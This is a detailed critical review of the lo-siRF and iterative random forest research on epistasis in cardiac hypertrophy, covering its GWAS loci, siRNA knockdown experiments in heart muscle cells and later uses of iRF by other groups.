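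One locus belongs to all three interactions. This could have a biological reason, or it could be a by-product of a strong separate effect, as may have happened with the fly pairs. The absence of *TTN*–*IGF1R* from the list counts against the second explanation, because *TTN* had the strongest association of any locus in Khurshid and colleagues' GWAS.

*LOC157273;TNKS* passed only in combination with *CCDC141*. Wang and colleagues call a locus hypostatic if its effect is stable only when it interacts with another. The variants first had to pass a GWAS screen for separate effects, so this locus must have had some association of its own with heart mass, at least in the training group.

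According to the abstract of the journal version, *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (2025), lo-siRF identified loci that were insignificant in genome-wide association studies (GWAS). The chief example is *IGF1R*, which did not reach significance in the team's own GWAS. In Khurshid and colleagues' larger study, published eight months before the preprint, *IGF1R* had a p-value of 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, just below the usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. In their analysis of Europeans only, it was 7.7 × 10⁻⁸, just above the threshold. lo-siRF detected a real association using fewer people, which is a point in its favour. But a larger GWAS found the same locus without considering interactions, so finding *IGF1R* does not require a search for interactions.

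### The neighbours *TTN* and *CCDC141*

*IGF1R* is on chromosome 15 and *CCDC141* is on chromosome 2, so linkage disequilibrium between them is not a serious concern. *TTN* and *CCDC141*, however, are neighbours on chromosome 2, and the lead variants that Khurshid and colleagues report for them are about 280,000 letters apart. An unmeasured variant nearby could therefore make these two genes falsely appear to interact, as in the retracted gene-activity study.

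Wang and colleagues give two arguments against this. First, they report low LD (r squared below 0.6) between any two of the 283 variants. Second, the chosen *TTN* variants were much less likely than the other variants at that locus to lie within 10,000 letters of *CCDC141*, and the chosen *CCDC141* variants were somewhat less likely than the others at their locus to lie close to *TTN*.

An r squared of 0.6 is a correlation of 0.77, so variants just under the study's limit are far from independent. The limit is the default setting of FUMA, the program the team used to annotate variants, and pairs below it can still produce false interactions. In the earlier example of a false interaction, the two measured variants had an r squared of 0.36, and the unmeasured variant that caused the whole effect had an r squared of 0.25 with each of them. The study's rule would count all of these pairs as low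 LD. The distance comparison has a similar weakness, because variants much more than 10,000 letters apart can still be correlated.

Wang and colleagues made their conclusion more cautious between versions. In the first preprint, they wrote that the low LD suggested an independent role for each locus. In the revision, they wrote that LD between the two loci is unlikely to be driving the interaction.

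Khurshid and colleagues provide better evidence that the region contains more than one signal. After adjusting for their strongest variants, including the one in *TTN*, they found a significant association for a variant in *CCDC141* that changes the protein. Earlier researchers had assumed that *CCDC141* was associated with heart mass only because it affects the activity of *TTN*. This result makes it less likely that the *CCDC141* signal simply reflects the leading *TTN* variant. However, two variants in a region can have separate effects without interacting.

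Behr and colleagues excluded strongly correlated neighbouring genes from their red hair analysis. Wang and colleagues kept correlated variants in the search because removing them could discard real interactions, and they cite a recent study that reported interactions between loci in strong LD. Both choices have drawbacks. A more informative, though not conclusive, test would be to fit the separate effects of all known variants in the region and then check whether adding the product of a *TTN* variant and a *CCDC141* variant improves the prediction.

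### Replication and comparison with other methods

No study has confirmed the three interactions in another group of people. Wang and colleagues explain that formal replication was not feasible because the UK Biobank was the only large collection with both genetic data and heart MRI scans. They offer their data splitting, stability checks and laboratory experiments as partial substitutes.

The three pairs could also have been tested in the 9,661 people in the test group, who played no part in the screen, the forests or the ranking and outnumber the validation group by almost two to one. This would have directly checked whether the results were due to chance, though it would not have been a replication in a new population.

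Cohorts without MRI can help too. Khurshid and colleagues built a polygenic score for heart mass in the UK Biobank and tested it on 29,354 patients of the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the United States. Patients in the top tenth of the score were 1.75 times as likely to receive an implanted defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. Researchers could also test whether a pair of loci predicts disease. They would need very large cohorts, because disease is a less direct measure than heart mass and interactions between common variants are usually weak.

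All 29,661 participants were White British. The researchers restricted the sample to make weak associations easier to detect, and they say the findings do not automatically apply to other populations. Variant frequencies and the correlations between variants differ between populations, so a variant that is correlated with a causal one in this population may not be correlated with it in another.

The team also ran two established methods on the same 1,405 variants. The first was an exhaustive search that fits a regression to every pair, with a term for each variant and a term for their product. With 986,310 pairs, a pair needs a p-value below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to be significant after the standard correction for multiple testing. The second was MAPIT, which they ran only on variants with a frequency above 5%. They conclude from the comparison that existing methods are limited on traits with a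 weak signal, and they report the details on a supplementary webpage.

If the other methods miss the three pairs, they may lack power, or the pairs may not interact. The regression search at least tests for non-additivity on a stated scale. Unusually low p-values for the three pairs in that search would support lo-siRF, even if they did not pass the strict threshold, because the correction would then need to cover only three tests. The preprint's main text does not give those p-values.

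Wang and colleagues present lo-siRF as the first stage of a process that should end in experiments. According to Kay, Ashley's team plans to refine the algorithm so that it detects more interactions, and to apply it to other diseases, including cancer.

### From loci to genes

Experiments on cells need specific genes to test, but a locus is named after the nearest gene, which may not be the one it affects. Wang and colleagues therefore used FUMA to link the 283 variants, and 572 others in LD with them, to 21 genes. It linked them in three ways: by distance, by association between a variant and a gene's activity in heart or muscle tissue, and by physical contact between the variant's DNA and the gene's.

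The evidence is strongest for *IGF1R*. About 82% of the variants at or linked to that locus are associated with the activity of *IGF1R*, although all of them also touch the DNA of another gene, *SYNM*. For the *CCDC141* locus, only 14% are associated with the activity of *CCDC141*, while more than half touch *TTN*, so the locus might act partly through *TTN*, as earlier researchers assumed. In that case, the *CCDC141*–*TTN* interaction could involve two sets of variants that both affect titin.

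The team then looked at RNA from 313 human hearts, 177 failing and 136 from donors without heart failure. In the donor hearts, the activity of *CCDC141* correlated strongly with that of two genes linked to the *TTN* locus (*TTN* and *FKBP7*) and two linked to the *IGF1R* locus (*SYNM* and *LYSMD4*). All four correlations were weaker in failing hearts, and only the one with *TTN* remained strong. The first preprint called this confirmation of the *CCDC141*–*TTN* interaction, whereas the revision calls it strong co-expression.

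The revised wording is more accurate. The expression of two genes can be correlated because the same proteins regulate them or because samples differ in how much muscle they contain, and neither explanation requires one gene's effect on heart size to depend on the other. The partners from the *IGF1R* locus also do not include *IGF1R*, and with 21 genes to choose from, some strong correlations were likely.

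For the laboratory test, the team chose the nearest genes, *CCDC141*, *IGF1R* and *TTN*, and silenced them in human heart muscle cells. They did not test the third predicted interaction, between *CCDC141* and *LOC157273;TNKS*.

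## Testing the predicted gene pairs in human heart cells

Wang and colleagues tested their predictions by lowering the activity of *CCDC141*, *IGF1R* and *TTN* in human heart muscle cells. The preprint and its revision report the same changes in cell size but use slightly different tests for interaction.

### Choosing a gene for each locus

The program FUMA had linked the six loci to 21 genes based on distance, gene activity and DNA contact. Only *CCDC141* and *IGF1R* were linked in all three ways. The link by distance adds little, because the lo-siRF loci were already named after the genes that their variants lie in or near.

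The evidence for *TTN* is weaker. Its variants lie inside the gene, and DNA from the neighbouring *CCDC141* locus touches it, so the missing evidence must be an association between the variants and *TTN* activity. Nearly half of the variants at or linked to the *TTN* locus are instead associated with the activity of the neighbouring gene *FKBP7*, and 83% are associated with the splicing of *FKBP7* or *TTN*. Of the variants in exons, 62% change the protein, and according to the revision, the locus may act through titin's structure. Silencing *TTN* has a different effect, since it lowers the amount of RNA rather than altering the protein or its splicing.

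The choice of gene is hardest for *LOC157273;TNKS*, the locus that the team left out of the cell experiment. Two thirds of its variants are associated with the activity of *MFHAS1* or *CLDN23*, and only 22% are linked to *TNKS*. More than 95% of the variants lie in DNA that is inactive in the left ventricle. In the revision, the team interprets this as a sign that the locus is inactive without its partner, but it may not act in ventricular muscle at all.

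### Connections in databases and donated hearts

The team also checked whether the 21 genes share functions and regulators, comparing them with the 382 genes that FUMA linked to any of the 1,405 screened variants. For each of the 72,771 possible pairs among the 382 genes, they divided the number of annotations the two genes share by the number that at least one of them has. Twenty of the 21 genes were in the databases, and these form 190 pairs. Sixteen of these pairs shared unusually many regulators (p < 0.05), compared with the nine or ten expected by chance.

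Some of this overlap would exist without any interaction. The genes share the regulators MYOD1, MYF6 and MYOG, which control muscle development, as might be expected when several of the genes, including *TTN* and *SYNM*, are especially active in muscle. *CCDC141* is connected to *SYNM* through the term "hyperactivity", meaning excessive movement, which is a trait of a whole animal and has little bearing on the growth of heart cells.

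The donated hearts provide more direct evidence because they show which genes are active together in the relevant tissue. The team built one co-expression network from the donor hearts and another from the failing hearts, then compared the connection between two genes with those between all other pairs in the same network. The first preprint gives p = 0.0026 for *CCDC141* and *TTN* in the donor hearts, so roughly one pair in 385 was as strongly connected. The connection was weaker in the failing hearts, where p was 0.006, or one pair in 167. The p-value for this drop in strength was 0.002.

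However, the two genes are also neighbours on chromosome 2, and neighbouring genes often share regulatory DNA. The networks also don't track hearts as they fail, because each heart was measured only once. Failing hearts differ from donor hearts in scar tissue and drug treatment as well as in disease.

The networks offer less support for *CCDC141* and *IGF1R*, the pair that lo-siRF ranked first. The network analysis sorts genes into modules, groups whose activity rises and falls together, and the two genes were in different modules in both networks. In the donor hearts, *CCDC141* belonged to a module for energy metabolism and *IGF1R* to one for the response to misfolded proteins. In the failing hearts, *CCDC141* stayed in the metabolism module, while *IGF1R* moved to one for muscle contraction and remodelling. The experiment did not silence *SYNM* or *LYSMD4*, the genes linked to the *IGF1R*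 locus that did correlate with *CCDC141*.

### Heart cells with and without a disease mutation

The experiment used induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells that researchers have reprogrammed so they can become almost any cell type. One cell line came from a 45-year-old woman with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, and the comparison line from someone without the disease. The woman carries the R403Q mutation in one copy of *MYH7*, a gene for the protein that drives muscle contraction. According to *Human engineered cardiac tissue model of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, this was the first mutation identified for the disease, and it is associated with severe symptoms.

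Over 40 days, the team turned both lines into heart muscle cells. One chemical activated the Wnt signalling pathway for the first two days, and a second blocked it for the next two. The team then replaced glucose with lactate in the medium, a standard way to remove other cell types. As expected, the cells with the mutation were larger on average than the comparison cells, and a minority were much larger.

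Two people differ in many genes besides *MYH7*, so a difference between the lines is not necessarily due to R403Q. *Studying Pathogenetic Contribution of a Variant of Unknown Significance* describes a stricter design for a different *MYH7* mutation. The researchers edited the mutation into a healthy donor's stem cells and compared the resulting heart cells with those from the unedited line, from a second healthy donor and from a patient with the mutation. A difference between the edited and unedited lines is much easier to attribute to the mutation. They also stained the cells for a protein specific to heart muscle before measuring them, whereas Wang's method uses no stain and relies on the lactate step to remove other cells.

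### Silencing the genes

The team treated the cells with siRNA for 48 hours under six conditions. Three targeted *CCDC141*, *IGF1R* and *TTN* individually, and two targeted the pairs *CCDC141*–*IGF1R* and *CCDC141*–*TTN*. The sixth was a control with scrambled siRNA, which is designed not to match any gene. Each condition had four wells of cells.

The siRNA treatment itself could have affected the results in a few ways. The team used one siRNA sequence per gene. An siRNA can also lower the expression of other genes whose sequences partly match it, so researchers usually repeat the experiment with a second sequence. The methods also give a single dose, 75 nanomolar, for all treatments. If this was the total dose, each siRNA in a pair was given at half the dose used when it was given alone. If it was the dose per siRNA, cells in the paired conditions received twice as much siRNA as the controls.

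To check the silencing, the team measured the RNA of each target gene after photographing the cells, using another gene, *RPLP0*, as a reference. They made five to nine measurements in healthy cells and three in diseased cells. This check did not measure protein, which can outlast the RNA. For example, if a protein has a half-life of three days, 63% of it remains two days after production stops. This could matter especially for *TTN*, because its protein, titin, is a structural protein already built into the muscle fibres.

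### Sorting and filming the cells

The team then detached the cells from their wells with enzymes and pumped them through a spiral channel 600 micrometres wide. Liquid in a curved channel circulates sideways as well as forwards and drags the cells along, while other forces push them away from the walls. The balance of these forces depends on a cell's size, so large cells gather closer to the inner wall and small cells closer to the outer wall. After five loops, the channel divides, and each stream passes a camera that takes 700 images per second. Separating the streams keeps cells of very different sizes in focus.

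For each condition in each batch, the team analysed 21,000 images, or 30 seconds of film. Software subtracted the background, traced each cell's outline and calculated the diameter of a circle with the same area. It then discarded clumps, irregular shapes and debris. Across both cell lines, the size comparisons include about 293,000 cells with silenced genes.

The method is fast enough to detect small changes in size that a researcher measuring a few hundred cells by hand would probably miss. But the cells float freely when filmed, so the method measures their size without the shape and tension they have in tissue. The debris filter also removes cells below a minimum diameter of 10 to 15 micrometres, depending on the outlet and the cell axis measured.

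### Changes in cell size

The table gives the change in median diameter relative to the scrambled control. A negative excess means the pair shrank the cells by more than the additive expectation.

| Pair | Cells | Partner gene alone | *CCDC141* alone | Both | Additive expectation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CCDC141*–*IGF1R* | Healthy | −6.6% ± 0.5 | No effect | −9.3% ± 0.5 | −6.6% | −2.7 points |
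| *CCDC141*–*IGF1R* | Diseased | −5.3% ± 0.4 | −3.2% ± 0.5 | −8.5% ± 0.3 | −8.5% | 0.0 |
| *CCDC141*–*TTN* | Healthy | Larger reduction than *CCDC141* | No effect | −5.8% ± 0.6 | Same as *TTN* alone | Negative, by inference |
| *CCDC141*–*TTN* | Diseased | Smaller reduction than *CCDC141* | −3.2% ± 0.5 | −3.3% ± 0.4 | −3.2% to −6.4% | −0.1 to +3.1 points |

The best evidence for an interaction is for *CCDC141* and *IGF1R* in healthy cells. Silencing *CCDC141* had no effect alone, but it added 2.7 points to the effect of silencing *IGF1R*. Combining the errors in the table gives this excess a standard error of about 0.9 points, so it is about three standard errors from zero. The result also does not depend on whether one measures diameter, volume or the logarithm of either, because if silencing *CCDC141* has no effect alone, silencing both genes should have the same effect as silencing *IGF1R*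 alone unless the genes interact.

The result depends on *CCDC141* having exactly no effect on its own. Wang and colleagues test each batch of cells separately and report the largest p-value, which is a cautious way to claim an effect but makes it easier to conclude that there is none. An effect that appeared in only three of four batches would count as no effect. If silencing *CCDC141* shrank healthy cells by 1%, the excess would fall to 1.7 points.

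The same treatment shrank healthy cells by 9.3% and diseased cells by 8.5%. Silencing the pair therefore made heart cells smaller in general, rather than specifically correcting the enlargement that the mutation causes. Silencing *IGF1R* could plausibly have this effect, because the gene codes for the receptor for insulin-like growth factor 1, a hormone that promotes growth.

### An interaction where the effects add up

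In diseased cells, the separate effects of *IGF1R* and *CCDC141* add up to exactly the joint effect, yet Wang and colleagues call the joint effect synergistic and report p < 0.0001 for non-additivity. They obtain that p-value from a separate model, fitted to the diameters of individual cells:

yᵢ = μ + β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + β₁₂xᵢ₁xᵢ₂ + εᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is the diameter of cell *i* in micrometres, μ is a baseline for the cell's batch, and εᵢ is random error. The variable *x*ᵢ₁ is 1 if the treatment silenced gene 1 and 0 if not, and *x*ᵢ₂ does the same for gene 2. The model is a quantile regression, so it describes the median or another chosen quantile of the distribution instead of the mean. The interaction is β₁₂, and the effects are additive if it is zero.

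Suppose the median control cell is 20 micrometres wide. By the percentages in the table, silencing *IGF1R* in diseased cells reduces the median width by 1.06 micrometres, silencing *CCDC141* reduces it by 0.64 and silencing both reduces it by 1.70, so β₁₂ is zero. The large number of cells cannot explain the discrepancy either. The errors in the table imply a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for the excess of the joint effect over the sum of the separate effects, and a p-value below 0.0001 would need an excess of nearly three points.

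The change of units from percentages to micrometres does not explain it, because both measure departures from a sum of changes in diameter. There are three more likely explanations:

- The regression uses different cells. The percentages average two to four batches, but the regression in the revision includes only batches in which silencing removed more than 60% of the target RNA.
- The regression weights the batches differently. Suppose one batch has 40,000 cells and an excess of −1 point, and another has 10,000 cells and an excess of +1. The average of the two batches is zero, but a model that counts cells equally gives about −0.6.
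- The interaction may be concentrated among the largest cells. The team also fitted the model at the 60th to 90th percentiles, and found that silencing a pair shrank large cells by a greater percentage than small ones, while silencing single genes did not.

An interaction among the largest cells would be medically interesting because these cells are the abnormal ones. However, the debris filter could produce part of this pattern. When a treatment shrinks small cells below the minimum diameter, the filter removes them from the data, so small cells seem to have shrunk less than they did. This bias is strongest for the treatments that shrink cells the most, which are usually the pairs.

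In the revision, the team got similar p-values and the same directions when it replaced each diameter with its rank, mapped the ranks to a bell curve and fitted an ordinary regression. This is a useful check on the choice of scale, but the percentages for diseased cells are so close to additive that the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. If the effects multiply, the expected joint change in diameter is −8.3%, so the observed −8.5% is slightly synergistic. If cell volume is calculated as that of a sphere, the additive expectation is −24.4% and the observed change is −23.4%, so the genes slightly counteract each other. These percentages could not produce a result that held on every scale, which again suggests that the regression used a different selection or weighting of cells. Wang and colleagues do not reconcile the two results.

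### Opposite signs for *CCDC141* and *TTN*

Wang and colleagues write that silencing *CCDC141* and *TTN* together produced a pronounced reduction compared with silencing either gene alone. Silencing both genes gave a reduction of 5.8% in healthy cells and 3.3% in diseased cells. In diseased cells, silencing *CCDC141* alone gave a reduction of 3.2%, so silencing *TTN* as well added almost nothing.

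The revision reports that the interaction is non-additive in both cell lines but in opposite directions. From the numbers, the two genes appear to reinforce each other in healthy cells and counteract each other in diseased cells. The pattern is reversed for cell roundness.

A gene's effect may well depend on the state of the muscle, and titin and myosin work in the same contractile machinery. But accepting an interaction of either sign makes for a weak test of the prediction. lo-siRF records whether each locus is high or low, but the team ignored these signs when ranking candidates for the laboratory. A departure from additivity in either direction therefore counted as confirmation, and only exact additivity could have counted against the prediction. With tens of thousands of cells per condition, even a negligible departure is likely to be statistically significant.

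The team also measured texture by counting bright spots inside each cell and dividing by the cell's area in pixels. Silencing *CCDC141* and *IGF1R* together raised this density more than silencing *IGF1R* alone. Part of this could be a side effect of cell size. If a healthy cell's diameter falls by 9.3%, its area falls by 18%, so the same number of spots gives a 22% higher density. The texture result is therefore not independent evidence of an interaction.

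### A few batches and many cells

Cells in a batch are treated together and share the same differentiation, siRNA mixture and handling, so they are not independent tests of the treatment. The team had two to four batches per condition. They also combined the four wells of each condition into one sample before filming, so they could not compare wells.

The regression gives each batch its own baseline, which accounts for batches whose cells are larger or smaller overall, but not for batches that respond more or less strongly to a treatment. Suppose there are three batches per condition, and each treatment effect varies independently between batches with the same standard deviation. The standard error of the excess then equals that standard deviation, and filming more cells does not reduce it. If the effects vary by 0.5 points between batches, the excess of 2.7 points in healthy cells is more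 than five standard errors from zero. If they vary by two points, it is 1.4 standard errors from zero. The error bars in the preprint come from resampling tens of thousands of cells and probably understate this variation.

The rule of reporting the largest p-value across batches strengthens the evidence for the separate effects of the treatments, since each effect had to appear in every batch. The non-additivity test pools cells from the accepted batches, so the rule does not protect it in the same way.

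Differences in silencing can also look like an interaction. Suppose *CCDC141* has no effect on healthy cells, and the cells shrink in proportion to the *IGF1R* RNA removed, by 10% if all of it is gone. If the *IGF1R* siRNA removed 66% of that RNA when used alone and 93% when used with the *CCDC141* siRNA, the cells would shrink by 6.6% and 9.3%, as observed. Both levels of silencing would pass the 60% limit.

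The revision addresses this concern with a simulation, which found that differences as large as those observed do not usually produce many false positives when the signal is weak compared with the noise. This makes the explanation less likely but does not exclude it. In the real data, the team could detect changes of 3% in median size with p < 0.0001, so a bias of similar size would also be detectable. Plotting the excess for each batch against the silencing achieved in that batch would address the concern directly.

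### No pairs for comparison

The experiment tested only gene pairs that lo-siRF had predicted, so it does not show how often other pairs of heart genes would appear to interact. The fly pairs raised the same problem, because Basu and colleagues did not report how many of the unpredicted pairs had support in earlier research.

*TTN*–*IGF1R* could have served as a control pair, because lo-siRF had not predicted it and testing it needed no new siRNA. *CCDC141*–*LSP1* would have been a stricter test, because lo-siRF selected both loci but found no interaction between them. If most control pairs were additive and the predicted pairs were not, the experiment would support lo-siRF as a method of choosing pairs. If the control pairs also departed from additivity, the result would show only that interactions are common in these cells or that the test is too sensitive. Testing a few randomly chosen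 pairs of genes active in the heart would help distinguish these possibilities.

Adding control pairs would also require more batches. Each pair needs its own joint condition, and each new gene needs a single-gene condition. Testing three control pairs alongside lo-siRF's three predicted pairs would roughly double the number of conditions, and each condition would need enough batches to estimate the variation between batches.

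### From a knockdown to a person's variants

If better-controlled experiments confirmed the interaction between *CCDC141* and *IGF1R* in cells, they would demonstrate biological epistasis, but they would not show that the variants interact in people.

A knockdown removes most of a gene's RNA within two days. A common variant usually changes a gene's activity much less, and does so from conception. A gene's effect may level off or reverse between the smaller change and the larger one. Two genes could therefore have additive effects across the natural range of activity in people, and interact only when both are almost switched off.

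The direction of the effect also matters. Silencing *IGF1R* made cells smaller, so a variant that raises its activity might be expected to make the heart heavier. In its main argument, the preprint does not check whether the directions agree for the two interacting loci together. A closer comparison would use the variants' known associations with gene activity and the knockdown results to predict the sign of the joint effect, then test that prediction in the 9,661 participants in the test group.

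Cell size is only one contributor to heart mass. *Human engineered cardiac tissue model of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* notes that thickened heart muscle often contains disorganised cells and scar tissue along with enlarged cells. Cells from a single healthy person, grown in a dish for 40 days, are also not exposed to the blood pressure and hormones that act on an adult heart.

Editing the variants would be a more direct test. The variant rs7591091 in the *CCDC141* locus appeared most often in all three predicted interactions, so it would be a natural candidate. Researchers could make four stem-cell lines that differ only in whether they carry the *CCDC141* variant, an *IGF1R* variant, both or neither, and then compare the sizes of the heart cells grown from them. This would be difficult because the most frequently used variant may only be correlated with the one responsible, and the effects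 of common variants on cell size may be smaller than the variation between batches.

Even that experiment would not settle the population question, which needs a test for departure from additivity among people.

### Stanford's account of the experiment

In Stanford's January 2026 account of the work, Ashley told Kay that the team wanted to know whether it could establish causality, and that the only way was to manipulate the genes inside cells. The experiment supports part of the causal claim. Because the team manipulated the genes, the shrinkage of cells after it silenced *IGF1R* is evidence that the gene affects cell size, though the siRNA may also have affected unintended targets.

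Kay writes that changes in only one of the genes left heart cells relatively unaffected, but in the preprint, silencing *IGF1R* alone produced 71% of the joint effect in healthy cells and 62% in diseased cells. The experiment also temporarily lowered the RNA of the three genes and did not introduce mutations into any of them.

Kay also reports that cell enlargement fell significantly whichever two of the three genes the researchers silenced. The preprint and its revision include only two of the three possible pairs, so either Kay simplified the experiment or the journal article also includes the third, *TTN*–*IGF1R*. Smaller cells after silencing two genes do not show that the genes interact, since two genes with additive effects would also shrink the cells. If *TTN*–*IGF1R* gave the same non-additive result as the predicted pairs, that would be evidence against lo-siRF's ability to choose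 between pairs.

According to the summary in Stanford's *Researchers investigate genetic interactions linked to heart disease*, the work revealed how epistasis causes heart thickening and identified three gene pairs that affect it. The experiments knocked down genes in two of those pairs and measured decreases in the size of single cells, but none changed the thickness of a heart.

Ashley expects that doctors will eventually target more than one gene at a time, and sees epistatic pairs as the first place to look for larger effects. In the diseased cells, which are the relevant ones for treatment, silencing *CCDC141* and *IGF1R* together helped more than silencing either alone, but only by as much as adding their separate effects predicts. Silencing *TTN* along with *CCDC141* gave no clear benefit over silencing *CCDC141* alone. A combined treatment can still be worthwhile when the effects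 add up, but the median cell sizes give no reason to prefer an epistatic pair over any two genes with strong separate effects.

No other laboratory appears to have published a repeat of the knockdowns since the journal article came out in June 2025. A repeat with cells from several people, a second siRNA for each gene, and control pairs would address most of the doubts about the cell experiment without new genetic data.

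## Uses and evaluations by other research groups

Researchers outside Yu's group have applied iRF to a range of other data. The most active are at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers. They mostly use only the first step of the method, the weighted forests, to measure each feature's importance, without searching the decision paths for combinations.

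### A forest for every gene

Cliff, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *A High-Performance Computing Implementation of Iterative Random Forest*, introduced a variant called iRF-LOOP (leave one out prediction). It builds a network of genes from measurements of their activity:

1. Choose one gene as the outcome and use all the other genes as features.
2. Run the weighted rounds of iRF and record the importance of each feature.
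3. Divide the importances by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat for every gene. The importance of gene A for predicting gene B becomes the weight of an arrow from A to B.

The team applied this to 41,335 genes of black cottonwood, a poplar, measured in 720 genetically distinct trees. With that many genes, 1.7 billion arrows are possible. Only about 57 million (3%) had a weight above zero, judging by the size of the networks the team built from the strongest 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%.

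An arrow shows that one gene's activity helps predict another's, but not that the first gene regulates the second. For example, two genes that a third switches on can have arrows to each other even though neither affects the other. Because step 3 makes each gene's importances add up to 1, a gene that the forest predicts badly can have arrows as heavy as those of a gene it predicts well. Yu and Kumbier's prediction check would remove the badly predicted genes, but iRF-LOOP, as Cliff and colleagues describe it, doesn't include this check.

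The team evaluated the networks with the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard catalogue of gene functions, and did not check the arrows against known regulatory links. It connected two genes if they shared a GO term for a biological process. A term shared by *n* genes gives each pair a weight of 1/(*n* − 1), so the weight is 1 if only two genes share the term and 0.01 if 101 genes do. A network's score is the total weight of the GO connections it contains. For comparison, the team shuffled the gene names in each network 1,000 times and averaged the scores.

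| Network | Genes | Links | GO score | Average score after shuffling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iRF-LOOP, top 0.1% | 26,617 | 57,112 | 59.7 | 0.98 | 61 |
| iRF-LOOP, top 1% | 38,758 | 563,887 | 213.3 | 9.7 | 22 |
| iRF-LOOP, top 5% | 39,349 | 2,795,636 | 484.1 | 48.1 | 10 |
| iRF-LOOP, top 10% | 39,349 | 5,846,200 | 692.1 | 100.5 | 7 |
| Plain correlation, top 0.1% | 6,261 | 312,030 | 34.9 | 7.8 | 4.5 |

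The ratio is highest for the heaviest arrows, so the importances contain information about shared function. The plain correlation network scores lower despite having more than five times as many links, but those links involve only 6,261 genes. Step 3 gives every gene in iRF-LOOP some heavy arrows, whereas a few large groups of genes that rise and fall together can fill a list of the strongest correlations. Ranking the correlations separately for each gene would show how much of iRF-LOOP's advantage comes from the forests.

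The check also cannot show how many arrows are false, because Cliff and colleagues treat arrows without a matching GO connection as possible discoveries rather than errors. This is reasonable, since GO is incomplete.

### Weighted and ordinary forests compared

GENIE3, an older program, follows the same procedure as iRF-LOOP but uses ordinary random forests, so comparing the two tests what the weighting adds. Walker, Cliff and colleagues (2022) compared them in *Evaluating the performance of random forest and iterative random forest based methods*, using simulated and real gene networks from the DREAM Challenges, a series of contests in reconstructing biological networks. They also used two other real networks, one from poplar and one from thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a plant that geneticists often study.

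They conclude that iRF-LOOP produces higher-quality networks than GENIE3. The result agrees with Basu and colleagues' simulations, in which weighting maintained or improved accuracy. But five of the eight authors had also developed iRF-LOOP, so this was not an outside evaluation. The comparison also concerns the importance of single genes, so a better network is not evidence that the combinations on iRF's decision paths are real interactions.

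### Two programs with different scope

The original team's R package, *iRF*, implements the whole method. It combines the source code of two older R packages, *randomForest* and *FSInteract*, the second of which contains Shah and Meinshausen's random intersection trees.

Cliff and colleagues wrote their version in C++, building on Ranger, a fast random forest program, and spread the trees over many computers. The program grows the weighted forests and calculates importances. They mention random intersection trees only as a possible later step, so the program alone produces a ranking of features, without interactions or stability scores.

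In one test, the team predicted the activity of a single thale cress gene from 1.7 million variants in 666 plants. Five rounds of 1,000 trees took about 40 minutes on five nodes of the Summit supercomputer. The team estimated that the R package would need 33 days on a laptop for the same analysis, if the laptop had enough memory. They extrapolated this estimate from runs with at most 2,000 variants.

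Interactions at this scale are not easy to find, even with fast computation. If each split considers about 1,300 variants, the square root of the total, the chance in the unweighted first round that the first two splits on at least one path of a tree consider both members of a given pair is about 1 in 430,000. Across 1,000 trees, it is about 0.2%. Later rounds would not recover a pair whose variants have no separate effects.

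A University of Tennessee dissertation, *Extended Methods and Biological Networks using Explainable AI algorithm Iterative Random Forest*, extends the approach to links between different types of data in a method called iRF Cross-Layer. It combines this method with iRF-LOOP to build a large thale cress network as a source of hypotheses.

### Predicting CRISPR guides in bacteria

The Oak Ridge group has tested one set of iRF predictions in the laboratory. In CRISPR-Cas9 gene editing, a short guide RNA leads the protein Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA, which Cas9 cuts. Some guides work much better than others. Noshay, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum biological insights into CRISPR-Cas9 sgRNA efficiency from explainable-AI driven feature engineering*, trained iRF to predict how well guides work in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

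The researchers used published efficiency measurements for 40,468 guides and held out a fifth for testing. The 6,232 features described the letter at each of a guide's 20 positions, short runs of neighbouring letters, and calculated chemical properties such as the strength of the bonds between paired bases. On the test guides, predicted and measured efficiency had a correlation of 0.50, so the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

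The most important feature was the HOMO–LUMO gap of the base pair at position 20, next to the short DNA sequence that Cas9 needs to bind. This gap is the energy difference between the highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals. Noshay and colleagues conclude that quantum chemistry improves both the prediction and the understanding of guide efficiency.

The chemical properties are calculated from the guide's letters, so they contain no information that the letters lack. A model using only the letters and short runs of letters reached a correlation of 0.49, as did a model using only the chemical features. There are fewer chemical features (316 against 5,911), but the high importance of the HOMO–LUMO gap does not show that the gap itself affects cutting.

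The team also ran random intersection trees, with a score that compares a feature set's observed frequency in the forest with its expected frequency. The team's main findings, however, concern single features and the direction of their effects. Some of these are combinations that the team had supplied as single features, such as two Cs at positions 15 and 16.

For the laboratory test, the researchers measured a new library of 120,000 guides they had made for another project. A cut usually kills *E. coli*, so cells with effective guides disappear from the culture, and sequencing the guides before and after shows which ones worked. They trained a classifier on the 2,500 best and 2,500 worst guides in the older data. Its AUROC was 0.86 in cross-validation and 0.76 on the 2,500 best and 2,500 worst guides in the new library.

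The new score is good evidence that the forest learned something that carries over to a new experiment. The score would probably be lower for ordinary guides, since the test used only the two extremes. The experiment tested the predictions of the whole forest, so it is not evidence for any particular feature or interaction. The model did not carry over to human cells, where the correlation between its predictions and measured efficiency was close to zero (0.016 in the paper's text and 0.066 in its table).

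### Searches for interactions in other fields

Other researchers, like those in the mouse splicing study, have used the part of iRF that looks for combinations. *Potentially adaptive SARS-CoV-2 mutations discovered with novel spatiotemporal and explainable AI models* describes an analysis of 468 variants in 15,789 samples of the virus. The researchers used iRF-LOOP to predict each variant from the others, then ran random intersection trees on the decision paths. They interpret a set of variants that recurs on these paths as a sign of a biological connection with the variant it predicts.

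Shared ancestry is a simpler explanation. If a virus already carrying mutations X and Y acquires mutation Z and spreads widely, all its descendants carry X, Y and Z. X and Y together will then predict Z well even if the three mutations are functionally unrelated. This is the viral counterpart of linkage disequilibrium. It is harder to avoid in viruses than in people, because researchers cannot choose mutations on different chromosomes.

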